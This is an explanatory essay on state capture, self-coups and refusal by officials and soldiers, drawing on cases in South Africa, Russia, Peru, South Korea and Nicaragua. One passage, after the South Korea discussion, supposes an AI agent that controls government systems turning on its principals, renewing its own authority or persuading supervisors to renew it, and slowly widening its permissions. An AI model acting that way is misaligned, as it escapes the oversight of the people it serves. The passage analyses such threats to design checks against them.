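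The same tools could make capture harder. In Stigler's example, citizens ignored the oil quota because learning about it took more effort than the $25 they stood to save was worth. If an AI system could explain a rule to them in a minute and draft their comments to the agency, many more would find it worth objecting, although an agency that received a million such comments would need AI to read them. AI tools could also help the regulator search an application for missing tests, but they would help much less if the companies it regulates supplied the tools.

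## State capture by oligarchs and private interests

If an industry captures a regulator, the legislature can still rewrite the law or create a new agency. That remedy fails when private interests also shape what the legislature does. They can then block inconvenient rules, and they may be able to choose the ministers and prosecutors who would enforce the others.

Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000), in *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, gave this problem its best-known definition. They were studying countries that had recently left communism, and they separated three things that people usually lump together as corruption:

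- *State capture* means shaping laws, decrees and regulations through private payments to officials and politicians.
- *Influence* means shaping the same rules without such payments.
- *Administrative corruption* means paying officials to change how they apply rules that already exist.

Suppose a country charges a 20% duty on imported cars. If a dealer bribes a customs officer to ignore ten cars, that is administrative corruption. If he bribes members of parliament to exempt his company from the duty, that is state capture on a small scale. If the head of a state-owned car factory gets the duty raised by talking to an old colleague in the ministry, that is influence. The classification doesn't depend on the size of the bribe. An honest customs officer can stop the dealer from evading the duty but can't do anything about the exemption, because it is the law.

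The definition has since widened. *State Capture Matters* (Kaufmann 2024) includes lawful methods, because captors may have written the laws that make their methods lawful. It also describes how political scientists came to count presidents and parties as possible captors, so that the term covers "capture by the state" as well as capture of it. The wider definition covers more of what people worry about, but it is harder to apply, because it is easier to establish whether a secret payment was made than whether influence was undue.

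### Asking 4,000 firms

In 1999 the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development surveyed nearly 4,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries. Interviewers spoke to 125 to 150 owners or managers in most countries and 550 in Russia, at firms chosen at random within quotas for size and ownership. They asked whether the firm had been directly and significantly affected by private payments to officials in parliament, the executive, the criminal courts, the civil courts, the central bank and political parties.

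A country's capture index was the share of firms that reported an effect from payments, averaged across the six places. If 45% of firms reported an effect from payments in parliament and 15% from payments in each of the other five places, the index would be 20%. Managers could report an effect without incriminating themselves, since someone else might have paid. The survey separately identified "captor firms", which had made such payments themselves.

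Russia, Ukraine and Azerbaijan had very high levels of capture, while several countries in central and eastern Europe had largely avoided it. Hellman and Kaufmann report in *State Capture in Transition* that captor firms in high-capture countries grew more than twice as fast as other firms there. They were also more than five times as likely to say their property had become more secure. In low-capture countries, captors gained little.

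State capture slowed the growth of other firms. Firms in high-capture countries as a whole grew at somewhat less than half the rate of firms in low-capture countries, and Hellman and colleagues put the loss at about ten percentage points over three years. These ratios imply that a captor did roughly as well as an ordinary firm in a low-capture country. If firms in a low-capture country grew by 20%, firms in a high-capture country would grow by a little under 10%, and the captors among them by perhaps 20%. A captor still had good reason to keep paying officials, because a firm that stopped on its own would fall back to the slower rate.

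The captors were often newer firms that paid politicians to make up for the weak legal protection they received. Large, older firms with formal ties to the state had inherited their influence and didn't need to buy it. Captors later used their power to block reforms that would have taken away their advantages, which helped keep the law weak.

The survey can't show how much of the difference in growth was due to capture. Fast-growing firms have more money for bribes, and war or inherited economic problems could both slow growth and weaken the state. But Kaufmann describes a study by Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev that found a similar pattern without relying on managers' answers. They collected Russian regional laws from 1992 to 2000 that gave particular firms special treatment, and measured how concentrated the favours were among the five most favoured firms in each region. Politically powerful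 firms performed better and firms without power did worse. Capture also reduced the growth of small businesses and the region's capacity to collect taxes.

Capture was much lower in countries with strong civil liberties, even among countries that had reformed their economies at the same pace. Hellman and colleagues estimated that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce capture by 15 to 30 percentage points. The reason may be that journalists and opposition parties are most likely to expose a purchased law, though a captured government has a strong incentive to obstruct them.

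### South Africa

Jacob Zuma became president of South Africa in 2009. He was close to the Guptas, three Indian-born brothers who had computer, mining and media businesses and employed his son. They cared more about government jobs and contracts than about the wording of laws. Allies in the right posts could steer business to them from the state electricity company, Eskom, and the state rail and port company, Transnet. The deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, said that one of the brothers offered in October 2015 to make him finance minister and pay him 600 million rand if he cooperated. Jonas refused, but Zuma still dismissed the sitting finance minister within two months.

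Zuma did not control the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, an ombudsman whose independence the constitution guarantees. In 2016 she instructed him to appoint a commission of inquiry under a judge chosen by the chief justice. Zuma asked a court to set her instruction aside and lost. Meanwhile, journalists obtained a large cache of the Guptas' emails.

The ombudsman, the courts and the press had made Zuma a liability to his party, the African National Congress, but none of them could dismiss him. In December 2017 the party chose Cyril Ramaphosa as its leader over Zuma's preferred candidate, by 2,440 votes to 2,261, and two months later it forced Zuma to resign as president. If 90 delegates had voted the other way, the Guptas' allies might have kept control of the government.

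The commission, under Judge Raymond Zondo, began its hearings in August 2018, after Zuma had left office, and finished its report in 2022. It could document capture but not convict anyone. When Zuma refused to testify, the Constitutional Court sentenced him to 15 months in prison for contempt. He served about two months before officials released him on medical parole. The Guptas had moved to Dubai, and the United Arab Emirates refused to extradite two of them.

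By November 2026 the government had recovered 17.2 billion rand, or about $1 billion, according to SAnews' *Government recovers R17.2 billion linked to state capture* (2026). Courts had finished six cases, all with convictions, and were hearing another 15. The Zondo Commission had put the value of the contracts tainted by capture at about 57 billion rand, so the money recovered is roughly 30% of that, although the two figures may not count the same things. By September prosecutors had recovered 8.3 billion rand in assets and paid 3.68 billion of it to victims, according to SAnews' *SIU, AFU successes underscore government's anti-corruption stance* (2026).

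Nine years of looting have led to only six finished cases. In *Zondo exposed the corruption; now Madlanga is closing the net*, Cruywagen (2026) judges that the commission documented the capture meticulously but produced few consequences for the people responsible.

Reforms to prevent a repeat have also been slow. Of the 60 that Ramaphosa promised in response to the report, 34 are complete or nearly so, 11 are on track, and 15 are neither. Grange (2026), in *No procurement watchdog body yet, four years past State Capture report*, points out that South Africa still lacks an independent agency to fight corruption in government purchasing. The Constitutional Court then struck down the country's new purchasing law because parliament had adopted it improperly, which set back four of the promised reforms. The court acted as an independent court should, and the country now has to write the law again.

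Hellman and Kaufmann warned the commission in 2018 that prosecutions in other countries have had little success without reforms to the institutions that made capture possible. If they are right, the missing agency matters more than the small number of convictions.

### Russia

In 1995 the Russian government was short of money, so it borrowed from banks and offered shares in its best companies as security. Some of the banks that organised the loan auctions also won them. The government did not repay the loans, and the lenders kept the companies. A bank controlled by Mikhail Khodorkovsky obtained 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $309 million. Within two years the stock market valued Yukos at several billion dollars.

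The new owners, whom Russians called oligarchs, had a strong reason to keep the Communists out of power, since a Communist president might have taken the companies back. In 1996 they helped pay for President Boris Yeltsin's re-election campaign, and the television channels they controlled supported him. Vladimir Potanin, the banker who had proposed the loan scheme, then became a deputy prime minister.

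Vladimir Putin, who succeeded Yeltsin, met Russia's business leaders in July 2000. He told them they had largely formed the state themselves, through structures they controlled, so "perhaps what one should do least of all is blame the mirror". Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* uses the remark as its epigraph. By most accounts, Putin was also offering to let the oligarchs keep their companies if they stayed out of politics.

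Prosecutors had already jailed Vladimir Gusinsky, the owner of NTV, a television channel critical of the Kremlin, for a few days that June. They dropped the case after he agreed to sell his media company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the authorities had used his detention as a bargaining tool. Boris Berezovsky, another media owner and former ally of Putin, went into exile.

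Khodorkovsky went on funding opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003 on charges of fraud and tax evasion, and the government sent Yukos enormous tax bills. In December 2004 the government auctioned off Yukos's main oil-producing subsidiary to an unknown bidder, and the state oil company Rosneft bought the bidder a few days later. An arbitration tribunal in The Hague found in 2014 that Russia had aimed to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, not just collect tax. The tribunal awarded the main shareholders $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

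The oligarchs lost because their money and television channels were no use against a president who commanded the police. They also had few defenders, because most Russians thought the oligarchs had stolen their companies. Those who had acquired theirs through rigged auctions were badly placed to appeal to the rule of law.

Putin's campaign against the oligarchs is hard to count as a successful check. He used the courts against his opponents instead of strengthening them to restrain rich men. Businessmen who stayed loyal kept their fortunes, and some of his old friends acquired new ones. In Kaufmann's terms, Russia went from capture of the state to capture by the state. Kaufmann also suggests that badly captured democracies are more likely to become autocracies, a hypothesis he thinks researchers should test. Russia fits it, since resentment of the oligarchs made it easier for Putin to concentrate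 power, but it is only one case.

### The East India Company

Unlike the oligarchs, the British East India Company had an army. Elizabeth I chartered the company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, where at least 20 million people lived. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. It governed in India, with its own courts and coins, while remaining a London company with shareholders and a good deal of influence over Parliament.

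The British Parliament first gained substantial control over the East India Company because the Company ran out of money. A famine in Bengal around 1770 killed at least a million people, and perhaps several times as many, while the Company went on collecting taxes. Its military costs were also rising. In 1772 it asked the government for help, and Parliament agreed to lend it £1.4 million on conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general in charge in Bengal, with a council of four, and set up a supreme court in Calcutta. It also required the Company to show ministers its letters from India about revenue, government and war.

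The arrangement worked badly. Three hostile councillors could outvote the governor-general, and the court and the council quarrelled over who had authority over whom. Parliament tried again with the India Act of 1784, which created a Board of Control made up of members of the government in London. The Board could give the Company orders about war, diplomacy and revenue, but the Company kept its trade and the right to appoint its own staff.

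Later laws also took away the Company's trade, which had ended by the mid-1830s. In 1857 much of its Bengal army rebelled. After British forces put down the rebellion with great brutality, Parliament transferred the Company's territory and troops to the Crown in 1858.

The Crown did not take direct rule from the East India Company until 93 years after the tax grant of 1765. Money was part of the reason for the delay. Many members of Parliament owned Company shares, and men who had made fortunes in India came home and bought seats. The government also profited, because the Company agreed to pay it £400,000 a year from 1767. Distance added to the delay. A letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, so anyone who asked a question might wait a year for the answer, and even the Company's directors had trouble controlling their own employees.

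Politicians also distrusted one another. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed a bill that would have put the Company under commissioners named in Parliament. His opponents argued that whoever handed out the Company's lucrative jobs could use them to buy a permanent majority. George III let it be known that he would consider any lord who voted for the bill an enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it. The act of 1784 was easier to pass partly because it left those jobs with the directors. Fox's opponents had a self-interested reason to object, but they also had a point, because any power taken from the Company had to go to somebody else.

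The Company's army was of little help against Parliament because it was in India, while the directors, the shareholders and most of the lenders were in Britain. The Company needed Parliament to renew its charter about every twenty years, and it relied on the Royal Navy for protection. Parliament could threaten the people, the charter and the naval protection without fighting the Company's army. A company that could have moved its head office to Calcutta and borrowed there would have been much harder to control.

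The check did only limited good for Indians. It made their rulers answer to a Parliament in which Indians had no vote. Officials had fewer chances to enrich themselves after the 1780s, but the conquests and famines continued.

Zuma lost office nine years after he gained it, and Putin's government broke up Yukos nine years after the auctions of 1995. Parliament took 19 years to give ministers command of the East India Company's policy and another 74 to end its rule. In each case, someone outside the captor's control still held a decisive power: a party vote, the police or a charter. These cases support the claim that institutions can eventually bring a very powerful organisation under control. They give much less reason to expect that few people will suffer in the meantime, or that whoever takes over will be better than the captor.

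### Influence without bribes in established democracies

In rich democracies, private interests usually shape laws through lobbying and campaign donations, which are mostly legal. Kaufmann's index of capture, which covers 172 countries from 1996 to 2022, is meant to include such methods. The United States does fairly well on ordinary measures of corruption but substantially worse on this index. Part of the gap arises because about a sixth of a country's score depends on how much income and wealth its richest people have, since Kaufmann treats inequality as enabling capture. A very unequal country will therefore get a worse score even if its rich citizens stay out of politics.

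In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes in US national policy. For each proposal, they estimated what share of people in the middle of the income distribution wanted it and what share at the 90th percentile did. They also identified which major interest groups were for and against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

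Gilens and Page found that the preferences of affluent people and interest groups both predicted whether a policy change was adopted in the United States. Once these were taken into account, the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect. A change had about an 18% chance of adoption when a fifth of affluent people supported it, and a 45% chance when four-fifths did. Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not used that word for their finding.

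But average citizens often got what they wanted. When 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it about 43% of the time. The statistical model attributes this mostly to the influence of the affluent, who usually wanted the same thing. Bashir (2015) argued that the model tends to underestimate the effect of average citizens and explains very little of the variation in outcomes. Because the two groups agree so often, it is difficult to tell which one influences the government.

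*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the middle class and of the affluent agreed on about 90% of the same 1,779 questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens and Page replied that citizens have little power of their own if they get what they want only because richer people also want it.

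Neither side has much data on oligarchs. Someone at the 90th percentile of income earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, which is closer to what a senior engineer earns than to the income of someone who owns an oil company. The surveys also cover only the issues pollsters asked about, which leaves out the obscure tax clauses that a company is most likely to pay a lobbyist to obtain.

The result about interest groups is more relevant to corporations, and it doesn't depend on the comparison between the middle class and the affluent. Business groups can benefit from their influence just by blocking changes to the law. Only about a third of the proposed changes in the study became policy, so a company that likes the existing rules starts with the odds in its favour.

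## Self-coups: when the holder of lawful power overthrows the rules

In a *self-coup*, a president tries to keep the power of his office while escaping the legal limits on it. Those limits require him to leave when his term ends and, until then, to put up with a parliament and courts he does not control. Unlike the Guptas, who needed a president's help, and Russia's oligarchs, who spent heavily to keep one in office, he already has state power himself, because the army, the police and the civil service take his orders.

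### What counts as a self-coup

*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) defines self-coups as rapid moves by sitting leaders to "overthrow" their own governments and illegitimately keep or extend their power. In an ordinary coup, other members of the elite, often army officers, try to remove the leader. Powell and Thyne (2011) excluded one case from their widely used list of ordinary coups because the chief executive had stayed in office.

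A leader can also remove the checks on his power slowly, through steps that are each legal or nearly so. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls this "executive aggrandizement". Suppose a constitutional court usually rules against the president by six votes to three. Sending soldiers to lock the building would be a self-coup. If he instead has parliament add six seats and fills them with allies, he will usually win by nine votes to six, and his opponents will never have an obvious moment to resist.

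### How many there have been, and how many worked

Goldsmith combined eight existing datasets with his own research and counted 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Another 90 candidates did not fully meet his criteria. The Washington Post had reported an almost identical total in January 2021, an estimated 148 attempts since 1946, 110 of them in autocracies and 38 in democracies. Despite the similar totals, scholars do not agree even about where and when self-coups have happened, according to Goldsmith.

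Counts of self-coups differ mainly because researchers define the event differently. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counts only leaders who tried to stay in office past their original limit by going outside the constitution, and found 83 cases between 1945 and 2023. Baturo and Tolstrup (2022), in *Incumbent takeovers*, include gradual increases in a leader's power, and found 495 events by 279 leaders between 1918 and 2019. Zhu excluded most of Baturo and Tolstrup's cases because the leaders had gathered power without trying to extend their time in office.

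Of the 83 attempted self-coups in Zhu's data, 64 (77%) succeeded, compared with about 50% of ordinary coups. Zhu points out that a sitting leader can use the state's resources, take his time and often make the change look legal. Democracies also account for a larger share of Zhu's cases (36%) than of ordinary coups (20%).

Leaders who used the most blatant methods succeeded in all 28 cases. They abolished term limits, declared themselves rulers for life, delayed or cancelled elections, or installed a figurehead. Leaders who only changed the rules to allow themselves another term succeeded in 26 of 37 cases. Zhu infers that the outcome depends on how much power the leader already has, and very little on how badly he breaks the rules. A leader who cancels an election has usually made sure beforehand that nobody can stop him.

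The 77% figure is less informative about presidents who send soldiers to parliament. Zhu's list includes Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, who got the constitution changed so that he could run again, won, and left after his second term. It would omit a president who closed parliament but meant to retire on time. Datasets also record few of the leaders who sound out their generals, are refused, and drop the idea, so the recorded success rates for both kinds of coup are probably too high.

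Self-coups also seem to do longer-lasting damage. Zhu finds that a country's score on a standard measure of democracy usually recovers within two years of an ordinary coup but stays down after a leader has extended his own rule. One likely reason is that officers who seize power often promise elections, whereas a leader who has just avoided an election does not want to hold a fair one.

### Three presidents who tried to close Congress

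On the evening of 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. Soldiers with tanks took up positions in Lima and detained politicians and journalists. The heads of the armed forces backed him publicly. Most Peruvians also supported him. They had lived through hyperinflation and a guerrilla war and blamed the established parties for both. Polls put support for closing Congress above 70%.

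Foreign governments were the main obstacle. The United States suspended most of its aid, international lenders held back loans, and Fujimori agreed to elect a new congress that November. This fits Goldsmith's data, in which countries that receive more economic aid after a self-coup are less likely to hold competitive elections. But several large parties boycotted the November vote, and Fujimori's supporters won a majority and wrote a constitution that let him run again. He stayed in power until 2000, when a corruption scandal brought him down and he fled to Japan.

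President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala tried to copy Peru's Alberto Fujimori on 25 May 1993. He suspended parts of the constitution, dissolved Congress and dismissed the judges of the highest courts. The army went along at first, but the Constitutional Court's judges met anyway and declared his decrees void, and the electoral tribunal refused to organise the vote he wanted. The United States threatened Guatemala's trade privileges, which alarmed business leaders, who joined unions and civic groups in opposing him. By 1 June the army had abandoned Serrano, and he left the country. Congress then chose the human rights ombudsman, whom Serrano had tried to have arrested, as president.

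On 7 December 2022, President Pedro Castillo of Peru announced that he was dissolving Congress, which was due to vote that afternoon on removing him, and would rule by decree. Ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police declared that they would not support him. Congress brought its vote forward and removed him by 101 votes to 6, about two hours after his announcement. His police escort detained him on the way to the Mexican embassy. In November 2025 a court sentenced him to more than eleven years in prison for conspiring to rebel.

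| | Peru 1992 | Guatemala 1993 | Peru 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Backed him | Backed him, then changed sides | Refused the same day |
| Courts | He purged them | Constitutional Court ruled against him | He had no time to touch them |
| Money | Donors cut aid and won new elections | Trade threat turned business against him | Played no part in two hours |
| Public | Large majority in favour | Broad opposition | About three in ten approved of him |
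| Result | Eight more years in power | Out within a week | Out the same day |

In all three cases, the outcome depended on whether the army backed the president. But Guatemala shows that a court without troops can still influence soldiers who are undecided. The generals knew from the court's ruling that obeying Serrano was illegal, and from the threat to trade that it would be expensive.

The effect of public opinion is harder to judge. Fujimori's popularity probably reassured the generals that they were joining the winning side. Castillo also had loyal supporters, and around fifty people died in the protests that followed his fall. But most of his supporters lived in the rural south, far from Lima, and he lost office before they could act. Three cases are too few to separate the army's influence from the public's, because the one president the army backed also had public support.

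### South Korea, 3 December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative former prosecutor, became president of South Korea in 2022. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, where it had impeached several of his officials and cut his budget. By late 2024 only about one South Korean in five approved of him.

At around 10:30 on the night of 3 December, Yoon went on television and declared martial law. A military decree soon afterwards banned all political activity, including the work of the Assembly, and put the news media under military control. But the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it. The Assembly has 300 members, so Yoon's opponents had to get 151 of them into the chamber before soldiers could stop them.

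Police closed the Assembly's gates, so members climbed the fence, including the 67-year-old speaker and the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung. Lee broadcast his climb live and asked the public to come. Thousands did, and some stood in front of military vehicles. Helicopters carrying special forces arrived shortly before midnight. Officers who controlled the airspace over central Seoul had delayed them while asking what the flight was for.

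Soldiers broke windows and entered the Assembly building, where staff blocked the corridors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers at them. The soldiers fired no shots. The head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon told him by phone to break down the door and drag out the people inside. Kwak did not obey. A colonel in another unit, Cho Sung-hyun, received a similar order and told the reinforcements coming to join him not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

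At about one in the morning, all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. The troops began to leave, but Yoon held out for more than three hours before he and his cabinet lifted the order. If police had kept 40 of those members outside the fence, the vote would have fallen one short of the majority it needed.

The Constitutional Court later credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. Very few troops mutinied, but most went where they were ordered and then did as little as they could. At his appeal hearing in November 2026, former national police chief Cho Ji-ho said he deeply regretted not actively opposing the orders, while a retired intelligence commander said he regretted nothing (Yoon Min-sik, 2026, *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection*).

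### Removing and punishing a president

The first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because most of his party walked out. A week later 204 members voted to impeach him, four more than the required two-thirds, which suspended him from office. When investigators came to arrest him in January, his security service blocked them, and they needed a second attempt. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court voted 8–0 to remove him permanently (I-CONnect, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). The ruling came 111 days after the impeachment vote (The Asia Business Daily, *Unanimous Decision by Constitutional Court Justices*), so the country had needed a much faster check than the court on the first night.

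In February 2026 a Seoul court gave Yoon a life sentence for insurrection. The court found that he had illegally used troops and police to seize the legislature, arrest opponents and rule without checks for a "considerable time", according to ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026). Yoon says he only wanted to alert the public that the opposition was paralysing the state. Both sides appealed, and the higher court will rule on 26 January 2027. The prosecutors want a death sentence, though South Korea has not executed anyone since 1997. Death and life imprisonment are the only sentences available for the ringleader of an insurrection, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026).

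In a second case, prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. His lawyers say the flights were a response to balloons full of rubbish that North Korea had sent south. A court sentenced him to 30 years, and on 4 December 2026 an appeal court reduced this to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). If the courts are right, Yoon used his lawful powers to create an emergency that would justify taking more power.

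Only one of Yoon's sentences is final. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the court upheld seven years in prison for three offences. He had denied members of his cabinet their right to deliberate, falsified the martial law proclamation to hide this, and used his security forces to resist arrest. He had called 11 cabinet members to his office on the night he declared martial law, and several testified that he simply told them what he had decided.

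Yoon did try to make the meeting look lawful. Two courts acquitted him of lying about his plan to hold it, and the second thought he had probably wanted to meet the minimum legal requirements, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026). He cared whether enough ministers were present even while he was sending special forces into parliament. He had a practical reason, since officials and soldiers are more likely to obey an order that looks lawful.

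The prime minister, Han Duck-soo, had helped make martial law look lawful. A court sentenced him to 23 years in prison, which an appeal court cut to 15. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court sent the case back in November 2026. The court held that Han took part in the insurrection once martial law was under way, for example by pressing ministers to sign the decree and discussing how to cut off power and water to news organisations. It did not hold him guilty for his earlier conduct, such as suggesting the cabinet meeting.

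Such distinctions are a good sign, because the new government has its own motives, and a court that convicted everyone of everything the prosecutors asked for would look more like it was serving the new president than checking presidential power. Lee Jae Myung, who climbed the fence, won the presidency in June 2025. On the second anniversary of martial law, he promised stern punishment for those involved and new safeguards, including changes to the constitution, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026).

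### Nicaragua's slow erosion

Daniel Ortega returned to the presidency of Nicaragua in 2007 under a constitution that barred him from running in the next election. In 2009 judges from his party ruled that the ban did not apply to him. In 2014 the National Assembly, which his party controlled, abolished presidential term limits.

President Carlos Menem of Argentina had earlier made a similar argument, but unlike Ortega, he could not rely on the judges to agree. Zhu describes how Menem claimed that his first term should not count towards the limit because it had begun under an older constitution. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in 1999, and Menem accepted the decision.

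When large protests broke out in Nicaragua in 2018, police and armed government supporters crushed them, and more than 300 people died. Before the 2021 election the authorities arrested seven people who hoped to run against Ortega. In January 2025 the Assembly made his wife, Rosario Murillo, co-president and put the courts and the legislature under the presidency's coordination. It also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, which pushed back the election due in November 2026.

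Ortega did not need to surround the Assembly with troops, because it was voting as he wished. By the time Nicaraguans protested in large numbers, he had spent eleven years filling the courts, the police and the electoral authorities with his allies. South Koreans resisted on the first night, when those bodies could all still act against the president.

### The steps each leader attacked

The four presidents who moved suddenly all announced what they were doing on television, so no investigator had to discover it. Corporate fraud, by contrast, often goes undetected. Yoon kept his preparations secret, but the self-coup itself had to be public, as any self-coup does, because it works only if officials believe that the leader is now in charge.

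The presidents targeted the bodies that could judge them. Fujimori closed Congress and purged the courts, and because the army supported him, nobody could have enforced a ruling against him anyway. Serrano also dismissed judges, but they kept working. Castillo tried to prevent a judgment that was only hours away, but he had not secured the support of the people who would enforce it. Yoon tried to stop a vote that the constitution required him to obey. Ortega also began with the judges, but he used them to change the rule so that staying in office no longer broke it.

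Unlike Volkswagen and the East India Company, these leaders had the advantage of commanding the guards an outsider would have to get past. A president's subordinates are used to obeying him and have to decide, often within minutes and with little information, whether this order is different. A rule about who may hold power does not help at that point, because he is entitled to hold it.

South Korea's check worked because the National Assembly could end martial law without the president's cooperation or a long inquiry. The constitution already specified who could end it and by how many votes, so members could act the same night without arguing over the procedure. They still needed about two and a half hours, which they had partly because officers delayed the helicopters and commanders did not force the doors.

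An AI agent that a government had put in charge of its computer systems would start from a similar position of trust, with valid passwords and staff who were used to following its instructions. If it turned against the people it worked for, it might finish in minutes, too soon for a check that required 151 people to reach the same room. The agent's authority could instead expire every few hours unless people renewed it, so that a delay would work against the agent. This would help only if the agent could not renew its authority itself or talk its supervisors into doing so.

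Expiry dates would do little against the gradual method used in Nicaragua. An agent could ask for slightly wider permissions each month, with a sensible reason every time, and its supervisors could approve each request without ever deciding to hand over control. To prevent this, they would have to track everything the agent can already do and refuse some requests that look harmless on their own.

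## Refusal by employees, officials and soldiers

Breaking a rule on a large scale takes many people. Volkswagen's managers needed engineers to write the cheating software, and Guatemala's President Serrano needed generals to keep Congress closed. If such people refuse, the plan fails. *Defection* means refusal, exposure or desertion by the people an organisation needs in order to act.

Some writers think formal checks work mainly because the people who carry out orders can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens' interests, as far as they do, mostly because they depend on people at every level. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, and soldiers can question orders. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. On this view, a constitution restrains a president partly by showing everyone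 under him when to stop obeying, as the Constitutional Court's ruling did in Guatemala.

Yet many rulers whose own soldiers dislike them stay in power for decades.

### Why few people refuse alone

A soldier who is the only one to refuse an order will probably go to prison, but if his whole battalion refuses, the officer who gave the order is in more danger than the soldiers are. Each soldier's best choice therefore depends on what he expects the others to do, which makes disobedience a coordination problem.

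The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled collective behaviour with *thresholds*. A soldier's threshold is the number of others who must refuse before he will. Suppose ten soldiers receive an order to fire on a crowd, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The soldier with threshold 0 refuses without waiting for anyone. The soldier with threshold 1 sees him and refuses too, which is enough for the soldier with threshold 2. This continues until all ten have refused.

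If the soldier with a threshold of 1 were slightly more cautious and had a threshold of 2, the first soldier would still refuse. The other nine would each be waiting for at least two refusals and would see only one, so they would fire.

| Thresholds | Average | Soldiers who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

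The soldiers in the bottom row are the most willing to refuse, since each would do so if one other soldier did, but none will go first, so nobody refuses. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) make the same point in *Threshold Models Revised* with a crowd of a hundred. An observer who knew only how willing the average soldier was to refuse could not predict what the group would do.

Real soldiers don't follow their thresholds this exactly. In the middle row, if one of the soldiers with threshold 2 refuses before two others have, there are two refusals, and the rest follow as before. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups, and so easier to predict.

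The model also assumes that people can see who has refused. Under a dictatorship they usually can't, because showing dissent is dangerous. Kuran (1989) argues that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which makes the opposition look weaker still. A small, accidental increase in visible opposition can then bring down a government that seemed unshakeable. His later article *Now out of Never* uses this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised even their participants.

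Officers face the same problem during a coup. Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is more like a guessing game than a battle or an election, with each commander trying to join whichever side the others will join. Plotters therefore try to make victory look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact". They seize the broadcasting station and announce that "the military" has taken control. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that this claim is usually premature but can come true if enough commanders believe it.

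Controlling the news does not always make a coup succeed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that the plotters in Turkey in 2016 took over the state broadcaster and still lost. In Ghana in 1967, plotters spread plenty of confusion before mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. Those officers had very low thresholds for resisting the coup, and loyalty is one thing that can lower a threshold.

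### Who exposes a fraud

Exposure should be the easiest form of defection because one person is enough to reveal a secret, whereas a massacre may go ahead even if one soldier in ten refuses to take part.

Dyck and colleagues examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who set off the events that exposed it. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices the stock market, in 7%. Employees often learn of a fraud just by doing their jobs, whereas outsiders have to search for it.

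These figures cover only the frauds that somebody exposed. The same researchers later estimated that about two-thirds of frauds stay hidden. If so, employees expose 17% of the remaining third, or roughly one fraud in eighteen. The true figure could be higher, because some employees may have secretly tipped off the journalists who got the credit. But a large fraud usually involves several people, and most of them evidently keep quiet.

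Employees have good reason not to expose their companies. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those whose names came out, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. Many said they would not blow the whistle again.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. When a company defrauds the US government, a whistleblower can receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Such cases are especially common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study and 14% of those in other industries. Successful claimants received an average of $46.7 million each. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers after Enron had any effect. A legislature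 can therefore probably get more fraud exposed by paying whistleblowers, though the high average payment reflects the size of the companies in the study.

### Soldiers who change sides

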